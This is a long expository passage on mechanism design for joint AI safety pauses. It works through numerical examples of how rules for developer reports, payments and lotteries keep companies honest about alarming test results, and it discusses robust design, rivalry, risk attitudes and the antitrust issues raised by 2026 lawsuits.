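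Even an error in the objective alone can reduce welfare considerably. Suppose the designer thinks that developer 1 is alarmed with probability 0.5 and developer 2 with probability 0.2. Under dominant strategies, the probability of a pause when only developer 1 reports alarm and the probability when only developer 2 does can add up to at most 1.2. Developer 1 is more likely to be the only alarmed one, so the best rule sets the first probability to 1 and the second to 0.2. (If both report alarm, developer 1 pays 4 to developer 2.) Expected welfare is 2.04 if the designer's estimates are right. If the designer has swapped the two developers' probabilities of alarm, both developers still report truthfully, but expected welfare is only 1.56, less than the 1.8 from the 60% rule.

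### When the Bayesian rule stops working

The best Bayesian rule gave a 75% chance of a pause when reports differ. Let $p$ be the probability, in the eyes of an alarmed developer, that its rival is alarmed too. If the rival is truthful, honesty earns the alarmed developer

$$6p + 0.75 \times 2(1-p) = 1.5 + 4.5p$$

and posing as confident earns $7.5p$. Honesty is best only if $p$ is at most 1/2. At $p = 0.6$, the truth yields 4.2 and the lie 4.5.

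Suppose both developers know the real probability of an alarming result. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each hides an alarming result one time in six if that probability is 0.6, and three times in eight if it is 0.8. The table shows the resulting welfare, assuming the two developers' results are independent.

| Real probability that a developer is alarmed | 60% rule | 75% rule | Best Bayesian rule if the designer knows the probability |
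|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 4.90 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| 0.8 | 8.06 | 6.00 | 8.08 |

The 75% rule slightly beats the 60% rule when alarming results are no more common than the designer assumed, but loses by much more when they are common. The 60% rule is truthful in every row. It is also always the best dominant-strategy rule, because both developers are equally likely to get an alarming result.

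The 60% rule does poorly when alarming results are rare. If $p$ is at most 1/3, a rule that pauses whenever either developer reports an alarm, with compensation of 4 when the reports differ, is Bayesian truthful. At $p = 0.1$, the 60% rule achieves 30% less welfare than this alternative.

The 60% rule still rewards lying if an alarmed developer values a pause at less than the assumed 6. Dominant strategies remove the need to guess what developers believe, but the designer still has to estimate how much they value each outcome.

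### Beliefs about beliefs

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theory for relying too heavily on *common knowledge*, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. The 75% rule shows why this is a lot to assume. A developer that puts $p$ at 0.6 will lie if it expects an honest rival. If it expects a rival with an alarming result to hide it a third of the time, it puts the chance of the rival reporting alarm at only 0.4. It then expects to earn 3.3 from honesty and 3 from lying, so it tells the truth. But how often the rival hides its result depends on what the rival believes about the first developer, and so on, so the designer would need to know the whole chain of beliefs to predict the reports.

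Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, address this by making beliefs part of a participant's type. A developer's type would then include its test result, what it thinks about its rival's result, and what it thinks its rival thinks. They ask when a rule that makes honesty best under every possible set of beliefs must also make honesty best for each pair of test results. This is always true of a rule that fixes one outcome for each pair, because a developer could be certain that its rival is alarmed or certain that its rival is confident, and honesty has to be best under both beliefs. When each developer cares only about its own test result, this is dominant-strategy truthfulness.

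This doesn't yet prove that a designer who knows nothing about beliefs should use a dominant-strategy rule, because the designer could also ask developers what they believe and adjust the rule to their answers. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that dropping common knowledge might well lead to more complicated mechanisms instead of simpler ones. They look for conditions under which the simple rule is still right for a cautious designer, who judges each rule by how it performs under the worst possible beliefs.

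In the two-developer example, the 60% rule passes this test. Suppose every alarmed developer is certain that its rival is alarmed too. Each developer then considers only that case, so the designer faces the old constraint $6 \ge 10q$. Asking about beliefs doesn't help, because all alarmed developers would give the same answer. With a real probability of 1/2, no rule can achieve more than 3.6 under these beliefs. The 60% rule achieves 3.6 under any beliefs, so no other rule has a better worst case.

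The argument doesn't apply in every setting. Chung and Ely's result covers auctions of a single item. Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extend it to other choices with quasi-linear utility and private values, under further conditions. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, generalise it again. One of their conditions is, roughly, that a participant is tempted to tell the same lie whatever it believes about the others. This holds in the example because an alarmed developer can tell only one lie. If developers reported four different danger scores, which score they wanted to misstate might depend on their beliefs about each other. Zhang and Zhou note that earlier work has found cases in which dominant-strategy rules are not the best choice when this condition fails in certain ways.

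Zhang and Zhou also cover choices between two options, such as pause or release, when payments aren't used. If the designer can compel everyone to take part and a regularity condition holds, a form of voting gives the best worst-case result. The designer lists groups of participants in advance, and the pause happens if every member of at least one listed group votes for it. A developer that badly needs a pause gets no more weight than one that mildly prefers it, because developers could always exaggerate their need.

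*(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on a paper by Chung and Ely, raises the issue of side bets. Two bidders who disagree about how likely something is will both accept a bet on it, and a seller who arranges the bet can keep a share. So the rule that does best in the worst case may not be the seller's best when beliefs are more favourable. This objection is weaker for a safety regulator, since a bet between two developers only moves money between them.

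If the developers all know the true prior and only the designer doesn't, there is also a textbook answer: the designer asks each developer to report the prior, punishes everyone if the answers differ, and otherwise runs the best rule for the reported figure. Zhang and Zhou call this "rather unrealistic as a literal prescription". With two developers that can walk away, the threat of punishment is weak, and they could agree on a convenient false figure.

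### Using correlation to catch lies

So far we have assumed that the two developers' results are independent, but similar training could make them correlated. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 that a designer who knows the exact correlation can use it to prevent participants from benefiting from their private information.

Albert, Conitzer and Stone give a small example in *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions* (2017). A buyer values an item at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 3 with probability 1/3. The seller will also see an outside signal, such as the bids in a related auction. If the signal is unrelated to the buyer's value, the most the seller can earn on average is 1, which she can do by setting a fixed price. Now suppose the signal is high with probability 1/4 when the buyer's value is 1, and with probability 3/4 when it is 3. The seller can offer to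 charge 4 if the signal is high and nothing if it is low. A buyer who values the item at 1 then expects to pay 1, and a buyer who values it at 3 expects to pay 3, so both are just willing to accept. The seller earns 5/3 on average, as much as she could if she knew the buyer's value.

The same trick would work on the two developers. Suppose each is alarmed half the time and their results agree 75% of the time. The ideal rule calls for a pause whenever either developer reports alarm, and if only one does, that developer pays the other 4. An alarmed developer then earns 5 on average by reporting honestly and 7.5 by claiming to be confident.

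To close this gap, the designer attaches a bet to every report of confidence. A public fund pays the developer 1.25 if its rival also reports confidence, and the developer pays the fund 3.75 if its rival reports alarm. A confident developer breaks even on average, because $0.75 \times 1.25 = 0.25 \times 3.75$. An alarmed developer that reports confidence expects its rival to report alarm 75% of the time, so it loses 2.5 on average, exactly what it would have gained by lying. The fund also breaks even, and welfare reaches its maximum of 5, compared with 4.8 under the 60% rule.

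The designer has to relax the participation constraint to get this result, because a confident developer loses 3.75 whenever its rival is alarmed. It takes part only if it expects to break even on average, and here the rule turns out to depend on a single number:

- If the results agree only 70% of the time, a confident developer loses 0.25 on average and refuses to take part.
- If they agree 80% of the time, an alarmed developer earns 5.25 by posing as confident and 5.2 by telling the truth, so it lies. A bigger bet would make honesty pay again, but the fund would lose money.

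The bets also grow as the correlation weakens. If the results agreed 55% of the time, a confident developer with an alarmed rival would have to pay about 7. At 51% it would have to pay about 27, more than four times what a pause is worth to an alarmed developer. Albert and colleagues prove a related result: if the true distribution might be arbitrarily close to independence, no finite number of observations lets a seller guarantee noticeably more than she could earn with independent values.

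The economist Zvika Neeman identified a different weakness in 2004. The bets separate honest developers from dishonest ones only if a developer's beliefs about its rival reveal its own preferences. In the example, an alarmed developer always thinks its rival is probably alarmed, and a confident one thinks the opposite. But a confident developer might hear from a rival's former employee that the rival's tests went badly. If it then puts the chance of an alarmed rival at 75%, it has the same beliefs as an alarmed developer. No bet on the rival's report can separate the two, and the confident developer expects to lose 2.5 on a bet meant to punish liars.

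### Designing for a range of probabilities

A designer who doesn't know $p$ may still be sure that it lies within some range. *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) describes a computer search for the best rule that makes joining and reporting truthfully worthwhile for participants under every distribution in a given set. The search stays manageable as the number of types grows, provided the set has a simple shape, such as an upper and a lower limit on each probability. It becomes much harder as the number of participants grows.

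For the two developers, the calculation is short. When reports differ, the largest chance of a pause that keeps an alarmed developer honest is

$$q = \frac{3p}{6p - 1}$$

for any $p$ above 1/3. This falls as $p$ rises, so the designer only has to worry about the highest probability that an alarmed developer might assign to an alarmed rival. If that is 0.6, the rule can pause 69% of the time when reports differ. If it could be as high as 1, the chance drops to 60%, which is the dominant-strategy rule again. Albert and colleagues prove the general version: a designer with no useful information about beliefs does best with a rule under which honesty pays in every separate case.

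In practice, a designer would estimate the range from data and could never be sure that it contained the truth. Albert and colleagues therefore also allow rules that are truthful with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They tested these rules in simulated sales to one buyer with ten possible values, where the seller also saw a signal with ten possible levels. The seller estimated the distribution from a sample, and the buyer then told the truth, lied or stayed away, whichever suited him best.

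With the Bayesian rule, which treated the estimate as exact, the seller lost money when she had few observations. Even after 10,000, she earned no more than with a safe rule that made honesty the buyer's best choice in every case. The robust rule did about as well as the safe rule in small samples and clearly better from about 10,000 observations onwards. It overtook the safe rule with fewer observations when the signal was more closely related to the buyer's value. With little data, the seller also did better by sorting the signal's ten levels into two groups, which left her fewer probabilities to estimate.

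Albert, Conitzer and colleagues prove in a longer paper, *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, that with enough correlation the number of observations a seller needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They recommend the method for markets with few bidders, where a seller can't rely on competition to push up the price. But they expect it to work best where someone constantly repeats nearly the same auction, as in online advertising. Frontier AI also has few participants, but it has far less data to learn from.

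### Could past test results supply the prior?

If ten developers each tested one new model a month, they would need more than 80 years to produce 10,000 results. The two-developer rule requires far fewer because it depends on one probability instead of a hundred. Suppose a regulator has 20 comparable past results, 10 of them alarming. A standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of an alarming result runs from about 27% to 73%. If the regulator designed the rule for the upper end, it could raise the chance of a pause from 60% to 65%, which adds only 0.05 to welfare if the real probability is 1/2. With 200 results, half of them alarming, it could raise the chance of a pause to about 71%.

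These calculations treat each result as a new draw from the same distribution, but AI models change too fast for that assumption to hold. A developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one may have abilities that no earlier model had. By the time a regulator had collected 200 results, most would be for models that nobody planned to release any more. Tests also improve, so a rise in alarming results could mean that models had become more dangerous or that the tests had become better at finding danger.

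Besides the overall share of alarming results, the regulator needs to know how likely a developer with an alarming result thinks it is that its rival has one too, because truthful reporting depends on that belief. If only 10% of results are alarming but they usually occur together, the developer may put this probability well above one half. To estimate it, the regulator would need pairs of results from similar models. In 40 such pairs, developer 1 would have an alarming result in about four, so the estimate would depend entirely on its rival's results in those four cases.

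Past reports may also be false, and under the 75% rule they can badly mislead the regulator. Suppose developers really get alarming results 60% of the time. They hide one in six of these, so the regulator sees reports of alarm 50% of the time, which is the rate it assumed when it chose the rule. If the real figure is 80%, they hide three in eight, and the regulator again sees 50%. This happens because developers with alarming results keep hiding them until honesty and lying serve them equally well, and the regulator set the rule so that this point comes when 50% of reports are alarming. The data would therefore seem to confirm the wrong prior however long the regulator collected them. Albert and colleagues warn in general terms that misreporting under a badly calibrated rule biases later estimates.

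A regulator could avoid this by starting with the 60% rule, under which developers report truthfully, and using their reports to improve the rule later. But developers that expected their reports to affect the later rule would have a new reason to lie. Reporting confidence would lower the regulator's estimate of $p$ and could lead to a rule that suited them better.

Auction designers can partly solve this problem by setting each buyer's price using only the other buyers' bids, or by splitting the buyers into two random groups and using each group's bids to set prices for the other. No buyer can then influence her own price, and the designer needs no prior. This works well with hundreds of similar buyers, but with two developers, each one's terms would depend on a single report from its closest rival. A joint pause also needs terms that fit both developers.

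The best evidence of how likely an alarming result is would come from tests that developers neither choose nor report themselves. The European Commission has the power to run such tests and could build up a record of results over several years. Even that record wouldn't settle whether a Bayesian rule is truthful, because that depends on what a developer with an alarming result believes about its rival. A developer that has just hired some of its rival's safety staff may know far more than the record shows.

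## What if developers care about more than their own money?

A dominant-strategy rule protects the designer from wrong guesses about beliefs, but the 60% rule still assumes quasi-linear utility, which Conitzer and Sandholm called "quite unrealistic". This excludes developers that want a rival to do badly, prefer a gamble to a sure gain, or face losses that money can't compensate for.

The model can include developers that care about more than money. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If that is right, the company may put a higher value on a pause after an alarming result. Suppose it values the pause at 9 instead of 6. If its rival is alarmed too, reporting truthfully is worth 9 to the company and posing as confident is worth $0.6 \times (9 + 4) = 7.8$, so the 60% rule still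 works.

### When a rival's gain hurts

Each developer now maximizes its own payoff minus a fraction $\alpha$ of its rival's. At $\alpha = 0$ it cares only about its own payoff, and at $\alpha = 1$ only about the difference between the two. A developer can have a reason to do this without being spiteful, because a rival that gains 10 can spend it on computing power and win customers, so part of that gain may come out of the developer's own future profits.

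Suppose both developers are alarmed. If both tell the truth, each gets 6, which is worth $6 - 6\alpha$ to a developer that resents its rival's 6. If one poses as confident and the lottery picks a pause, it gets 10 and its rival gets 2. The lie is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times (10 - 2\alpha) = 6 - 1.2\alpha.$$

Lying yields more than telling the truth for any $\alpha$ above 0. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the truth yields 5.4 and the lie 5.88. The 60% rule had left the two options exactly equal, so even slight pleasure in a rival's smaller gain makes lying the better option.

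Confident developers would also stop taking part. The payment of 4 covers a confident developer's loss from the pause, but its alarmed rival still comes out 2 ahead, and it now minds that. It accepts a payment $t$ only if

$$-4 + t - \alpha(6 - t) \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{4 + 6\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

is the smallest payment that works. With this payment, an alarmed developer that poses as confident expects

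$$q\big[(6 + t) - \alpha(6 - t)\big] = q\big[6 - 6\alpha + (1 + \alpha)t\big] = 10q.$$

The truth is worth $6 - 6\alpha$, so the repaired rule can pause with a probability of at most

$$q = 0.6(1 - \alpha).$$

| Weight on the rival's payoff ($\alpha$) | Payment to the confident developer | Chance of a pause when reports differ | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 54% | 3.54 |
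| 0.25 | 4.4 | 45% | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 30% | 3.3 |

The last column leaves out how the developers feel about each other's gains. Even strong rivalry reduces welfare fairly little in this example, provided the designer knows $\alpha$. If the designer overestimates it, developers still report truthfully, but the rule pauses less often than it could. If the designer underestimates it, alarmed developers lie and confident ones refuse to join. Asking the developers for $\alpha$ doesn't help, because a confident developer could exaggerate it to get a higher payment. A cautious designer would therefore use the highest plausible $\alpha$.

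(These calculations assume that the rival reports truthfully. What a developer loses from its rival's payoff depends on the rival's true type, so strong rivalry can turn a dominant-strategy rule into one that is truthful only if the other developer is.)

Developers could also wish each other well, which makes $\alpha$ negative. If each counted a tenth of its rival's payoff as its own, the rule could pause 66% of the time when reports differ. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. But the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify, so a designer could hardly rely on that promise.

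### When refusing to take part is dangerous

Rivalry also changes what a developer gets if it refuses to take part. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller with one item and several buyers, each of whom loses something if a rival gets it. One of its motivating cases is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them, so Ukraine earned money without selling them. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling nuclear weapons, and Russia reportedly cancelled debts of about $900 million.

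A participation constraint usually compares joining with a fixed status quo. In this model, a buyer who stays out still suffers if a rival gets the item, so the seller can influence how bad it is to refuse. The seller earns the most by threatening each buyer that, if it alone refuses, the item will go to the rival whose ownership would hurt it most.

Suppose a data centre is worth 5 to each of two AI developers, and each would lose 8 if the other got it. Selling it would hurt one developer more than it helped the other, so the seller keeps the data centre and charges each developer almost 8 for not selling it to the other. Both pay, because if either refused, its rival would get the data centre. The seller earns almost 16, and both developers are worse off than if it had never offered to sell.

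The threat still works when buyers have private information. In an example by Jehiel and colleagues, each of two buyers values the item at between 0 and 1 and would cause the other a loss of between 0 and 1 by getting it. All values in these ranges are equally likely, and each buyer knows only its own value and the loss it would cause. Under the best rule, the seller sells only to a buyer who values the item at more than 3/4, so 56% of the time nobody gets it. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 3/8. The seller earns about 1.11 on average, compared with 0.42 if the buyers couldn't harm each other.

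A regulator could use the same kind of threat. Under the 60% rule, both developers release their models if either refuses to take part, so refusing is worth 0. Suppose the regulator instead responds to a refusal by giving the other developer a government contract, which leaves the one that refused 3 worse off. A confident developer would then accept a pause for a payment of only 1, which leaves it with $-4 + 1 = -3$. The smaller payment gives developers less reason to pose as confident, so the chance of a pause when reports differ can rise to $6/7$, or about 86%. But the confident developer ends up 3 worse off than if the regulator had never proposed the rule, so the rule no longer Pareto-dominates the status quo, even though both developers chose to join.

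Refusing to take part can also become more attractive than the status quo, because an alarmed developer might delay its release even if its rival refused. If the confident rival would gain 2 from having the market to itself, it needs a payment of 6 to accept a joint pause, which is the pause's full value to the alarmed developer. The designer can prevent this by ensuring that neither developer pauses unless both take part, but then the alarmed developer must be prepared to release a model it thinks is dangerous if its rival refuses.

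Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to its threats, but admit that the seller may not want to carry them out once a buyer refuses. A safety regulator would have the same problem if it had promised to reward a company whose model it distrusted.

### Sure gains and gambles

Under the 60% rule, an alarmed developer with an alarmed rival chooses between a sure 6 and a 60% chance of 10. The two are equal only for a developer that is neutral towards risk. A cautious developer prefers the sure 6, so the designer can pause more often without tempting it to lie. If its utility is the square root of its gain, telling the truth is best as long as

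$$\sqrt{6} \ge q\sqrt{10},$$

which allows $q$ to rise to about 0.77.

A developer competing for a winner-takes-all prize may prefer the gamble of lying, because a modest gain is of little use to a company that expects to either dominate the market or fail. If its utility is the square of its gain, the constraint becomes $36 \ge 100q$, and the highest allowed $q$ falls to 0.36. Under the 60% rule, such a developer would value telling the truth at 36 and lying at 60.

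It is hard to say which description fits AI developers better. A large company with other sources of income, such as Google, can be neutral towards risk. A younger company that has promised its investors enormous growth, or any company close to bankruptcy, may be more willing to gamble. To be safe, the designer would have to choose $q$ for the most risk-seeking developer that might take part.

If developers are bold enough, a rule without a lottery is better. Under the lopsided rule that lets only developer 2 buy a pause, for 4, neither developer faces a gamble once both have reported, so the rule keeps their reports truthful whatever their attitude to risk. Its average total gain is 3.5, compared with 3.36 for a lottery with a 36% chance of a pause. The mediator's rule, which pauses only if both developers report alarm, also has no lottery.

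### When payments are too small or don't help

Under the 60% rule, a confident developer accepts a pause only if it receives a payment of at least 4. If the most it can receive is 3.9, it loses 0.1 from any pause and, since participation is voluntary, refuses to take part. The designer then has to settle for pausing only when both developers are alarmed. Welfare in this example drops from 3.6 to 3, the same as under a complete ban on payments.

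A developer may not have the money. The alarmed developer has to pay just when it is delaying its own product, and other rules require much larger payments. For example, the bets that exploit correlated test results required a payment of about 27 when the correlation was weak.

*Limited liability*, which stops a company's losses at the value of the company, also distorts what a pause is worth to a developer. Suppose an alarming result means that releasing the model has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 in damage, and the developer is worth 60. It can lose no more than 60, so it values the pause at 6, although the pause prevents an expected loss of 100. The designer would have to add the other 94 to the objective. Adding it could easily justify the cost of a public fund that allowed a pause whenever either developer reported an alarming result.

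Money may also be worth more during a pause, because a developer that has delayed its main product still has to pay for its data centres. If each unit of money is worth 1.25 during a pause, the payment of 4 is worth 5 to an alarmed developer that poses as confident. Lying then yields $0.6 \times 11 = 6.6$, more than the 6 from telling the truth. The designer can fix this by cutting the payment to 3.2, which a confident developer would value at 4, but only if the designer knows how much more the money is worth.

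Money may not be able to make up for some losses. Amodei argues in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A confident developer that shares this view, and thinks a pause would let such a state get ahead, might refuse any sum to pause. In that case, the rule can't include a pause when only the developer's rival is alarmed, unless the law compels the developer to accept one.

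### Would a joint pause be legal?

Developers that can afford the payments may still break competition law by making them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, a test called the *rule of reason*. But courts treat some agreements, including most of those that limit output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects.

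Felstead applies this to four versions of a joint pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- If each developer decides to pause by itself, without any agreement, the legal risk is small.
- If developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, there is a considerable risk that a court will treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each developer has a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails, a court might still see a coordinated restraint. The auditor's independence and the use of objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
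- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The mediator's rule resembles the version with a shared auditor. The 60% rule adds a payment from one competitor to another for delaying a product, which probably makes it harder to defend. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against a drug company that had paid makers of cheaper copies to delay selling them. The Court applied the rule of reason, but that company held a patent that might have kept the copies off the market anyway, and an alarmed AI developer has no comparable right to exclude its rival.

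AI developers already face a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

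*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and base their case almost entirely on public statements, including a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. If a court accepted their argument, two developers could be liable for a joint pause even if both had truthfully reported alarming results.

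The companies seem unlikely to get an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He fears that the combination would protect them from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to the companies' request for a broad exemption.

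Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One doubted that the law lets safety benefits offset harm to competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices would endanger public safety. Even favourable guidance would offer limited protection because, as Felstead points out, private plaintiffs could still sue.

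Sharing test results is probably easier to defend than a pause. An existing law protects joint research from automatic condemnation, but excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides a product. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses. He also describes a draft bill that would exempt sharing information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. The bill would probably protect the reports in a two-developer mechanism, but it is less clear whether it would protect the pause. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

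The subscribers' complaint also shows that the two-developer example leaves out customers' losses. If customers lose 3 from a joint pause, a pause when only one developer is alarmed has a total value of −1 instead of 2, so the best rule pauses only when both are alarmed. The public's interest in safety could easily reverse this again, but a designer who counts only the developers' gains can't tell whether it does.

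### What remains possible without money

If the rule doesn't use payments, the designer doesn't have to assume that utility is linear in money, and the search is still a linear program if the rule can use lotteries. But if the rule doesn't use lotteries either, a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s limits what it can do. When there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, somebody can sometimes gain by lying unless one participant always gets its way.

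For example, suppose three developers vote for a full release, a restricted release or a pause, and a tie leads to a full release. One votes for a full release and another for a restricted one. The third has an alarming test result, so it prefers a pause, then a restricted release, then a full release. If it votes honestly for a pause, the three-way tie leads to a full release. If it hides its result and votes for a restricted release, that option wins, which it prefers to a full release.

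Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a rule designed for one particular setting may avoid the problem. The theorem covers rules that must work for every possible ranking, and a designer who can exclude some rankings may find a truthful rule for the rest. For example, the median rule for joint delays works because it assumes that developers prefer delays closer to their ideal length.

Real developers may not fit this assumption. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to fix a problem, and a 3-month delay would cost it sales without giving it enough time. It likes 12 months best, no delay second and 3 months least. If the other two developers ask for 0 and 3 months, an honest request for 12 makes the median 3, the developer's worst outcome. If it asks for 0 instead, the median is 0, which it prefers.

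The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, such as pause and release. A government that could compel confident developers to take part could require a pause whenever either developer reports alarm, without payments or a lottery. A pause required by law would also avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that includes limits on the pace of AI development.

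In the two-developer example, this compulsory rule and the mediator's rule both stay truthful whatever the developers' attitude to risk. They also stay truthful when the developers are rivals, as long as $\alpha$ is below 1, because neither developer would then accept losing 4 to make its rival lose 4.

This changes if a pause hurts one developer much more than the other. Suppose both are confident, and the rule requires a pause whenever either reports alarm. A pause would cost the leading developer 50 and the trailing developer only 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the trailing developer gains $-4 + 0.1 \times 50 = 1$ by faking alarm. Requiring both to report alarm before a pause would keep the trailing developer from forcing one on a confident leader, but an alarmed developer would no longer get a pause when its rival is confident.

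### Rewards other than money

A regulator could offer a confident developer a non-cash benefit for accepting a pause, such as a faster review of its next model. Cash is equally useful to a confident developer and to an alarmed one that poses as confident, but a faster review may be worth much less to the alarmed developer, which needs time to fix its model anyway.

Suppose a faster review is worth 4 to a confident developer but only 1 to an alarmed one. When both are alarmed, posing as confident yields $7q$ and telling the truth still yields 6, so $q$, the chance of a pause when reports differ, can rise to about 86%. If the faster review is worth nothing to an alarmed developer, the rule can require a pause whenever either developer reports alarm. The regulator provides the reward, so the developers don't have to pay each other.

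This has two practical problems. The regulator has to make the review faster without making it less thorough, because some developers that report no alarming result may be hiding one. There also has to be a waiting time to shorten, and California and New York currently do not review models before release.

Access to computing power is more like cash, since every developer can use it. Offering it as a reward for reporting confidence would tempt developers to lie in the same way a payment would. It would work better as a reward for reporting alarm, provided developers could use it only for safety work. Felstead lists shared computing power among the possible forms of collaboration because it could speed up safety testing and help smaller companies.

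Suppose each alarmed developer receives computing power worth 4 to it when both report alarm, and an alarmed developer still pays a confident one 4 for a pause when reports differ. An alarmed developer with an alarmed rival then gets $6 + 4 = 10$ by telling the truth, which equals the most it could get by posing as confident. The rule can therefore pause whenever either developer reports alarm. A confident developer has no reason to fake alarm if the computing power can be used only to fix a danger it hasn't found, because it has little use for such a reward. But if developers can divert the computing power to making their models more capable, the reward encourages false alarms and speeds up the race, so the regulator would have to monitor how they use it.

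## What if one developer's result says something about another's model?

Every version of the two-developer example so far has assumed *private values*, meaning that what a pause is worth to a developer depends only on its own test result. The assumption held even with the bets on correlated results. A confident developer could guess its rival's result, but a pause still cost it 4 whatever that result was.

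One developer's test result is probably informative about another's model. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so a fault that one finds may well be in the other's model too, even if the other's test missed it. A catastrophe would also hurt both companies, whichever caused it. Economists call values *interdependent* when one participant's private information changes what an outcome is worth to another.

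### When a rival's alarm makes a pause worthwhile

Suppose an alarming result at one developer makes a joint pause worth 5 more to the other. The rest of the invented numbers stay the same.

| Test results | Value of a pause to developer 1 | Value of a pause to developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarmed | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Only developer 1 alarmed | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Only developer 2 alarmed | 1 | 6 | 7 |
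| Both confident | −4 | −4 | −8 |

A confident developer with an alarmed rival now gains 1 from a pause instead of losing 4. Both developers therefore want a pause exactly when at least one of them is alarmed. A rule that pauses whenever either reports alarm leaves nobody worse off and needs no payments. Its expected total welfare is 9, the maximum, compared with 5.5 for the mediator's rule, which pauses only if both report alarm.

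If the rival is truthful, neither type can gain by lying. An alarmed developer that hides its result loses a pause worth 6 if its rival is confident, and a confident developer that fakes alarm causes a pause that costs it 4. If the rival is alarmed, the pause happens whatever the developer reports. Truth is therefore an *ex post equilibrium*: for every participant $i$, every combination of true types and every false report $\hat\theta_i$,

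$$u_i\big(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}, o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}, o(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big).$$

The others' types $\theta_{-i}$ now affect both what the outcome is worth to participant $i$ and, through the others' truthful reports, the outcome itself. The condition does not depend on a prior, so a developer would not regret reporting truthfully even after seeing its rival's result.

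However, telling the truth is no longer a dominant strategy. If an alarmed rival falsely reports confidence, a confident developer gets nothing by telling the truth and gains 1 by faking alarm. Faking alarm risks an unwanted pause, so it is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 80% sure that a rival reporting confidence is really alarmed.

A rule with a truthful ex post equilibrium can also have worse equilibria. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* shows that a well-known family of such auctions has many equilibria, a lot of them inefficient. In the two-developer example, if each developer expects the other to report alarm regardless, its own report changes nothing, so both might always report alarm and pause even when both are confident. But the developers can rule this out by considering each other's incentives. An alarmed developer wants a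 pause whatever its rival has found, so hiding its result never helps it. A rival that reports confidence must then be confident, and a confident developer facing such a rival has no reason to fake alarm. The same paper gives conditions under which such reasoning leaves only the efficient equilibrium.

A smaller effect also helps. If an alarming result adds only $b$ to the rival's value of a pause, with $b$ below 4, an alarmed developer has to pay a confident one $4 - b$ for a pause. When reports differ, the chance of a pause can then be as high as

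$$q = \frac{6 + b}{10}.$$

This gives the old 60% rule at $b = 0$ and an 80% chance of a pause at $b = 2$. At $b = 4$ and above, the pause is certain and free. But the designer has to know $b$. If it assumes $b = 5$ when $b$ is actually 3, a confident developer loses 1 from every pause its rival asks for, so it refuses to take part.

### Why several kinds of information cause trouble

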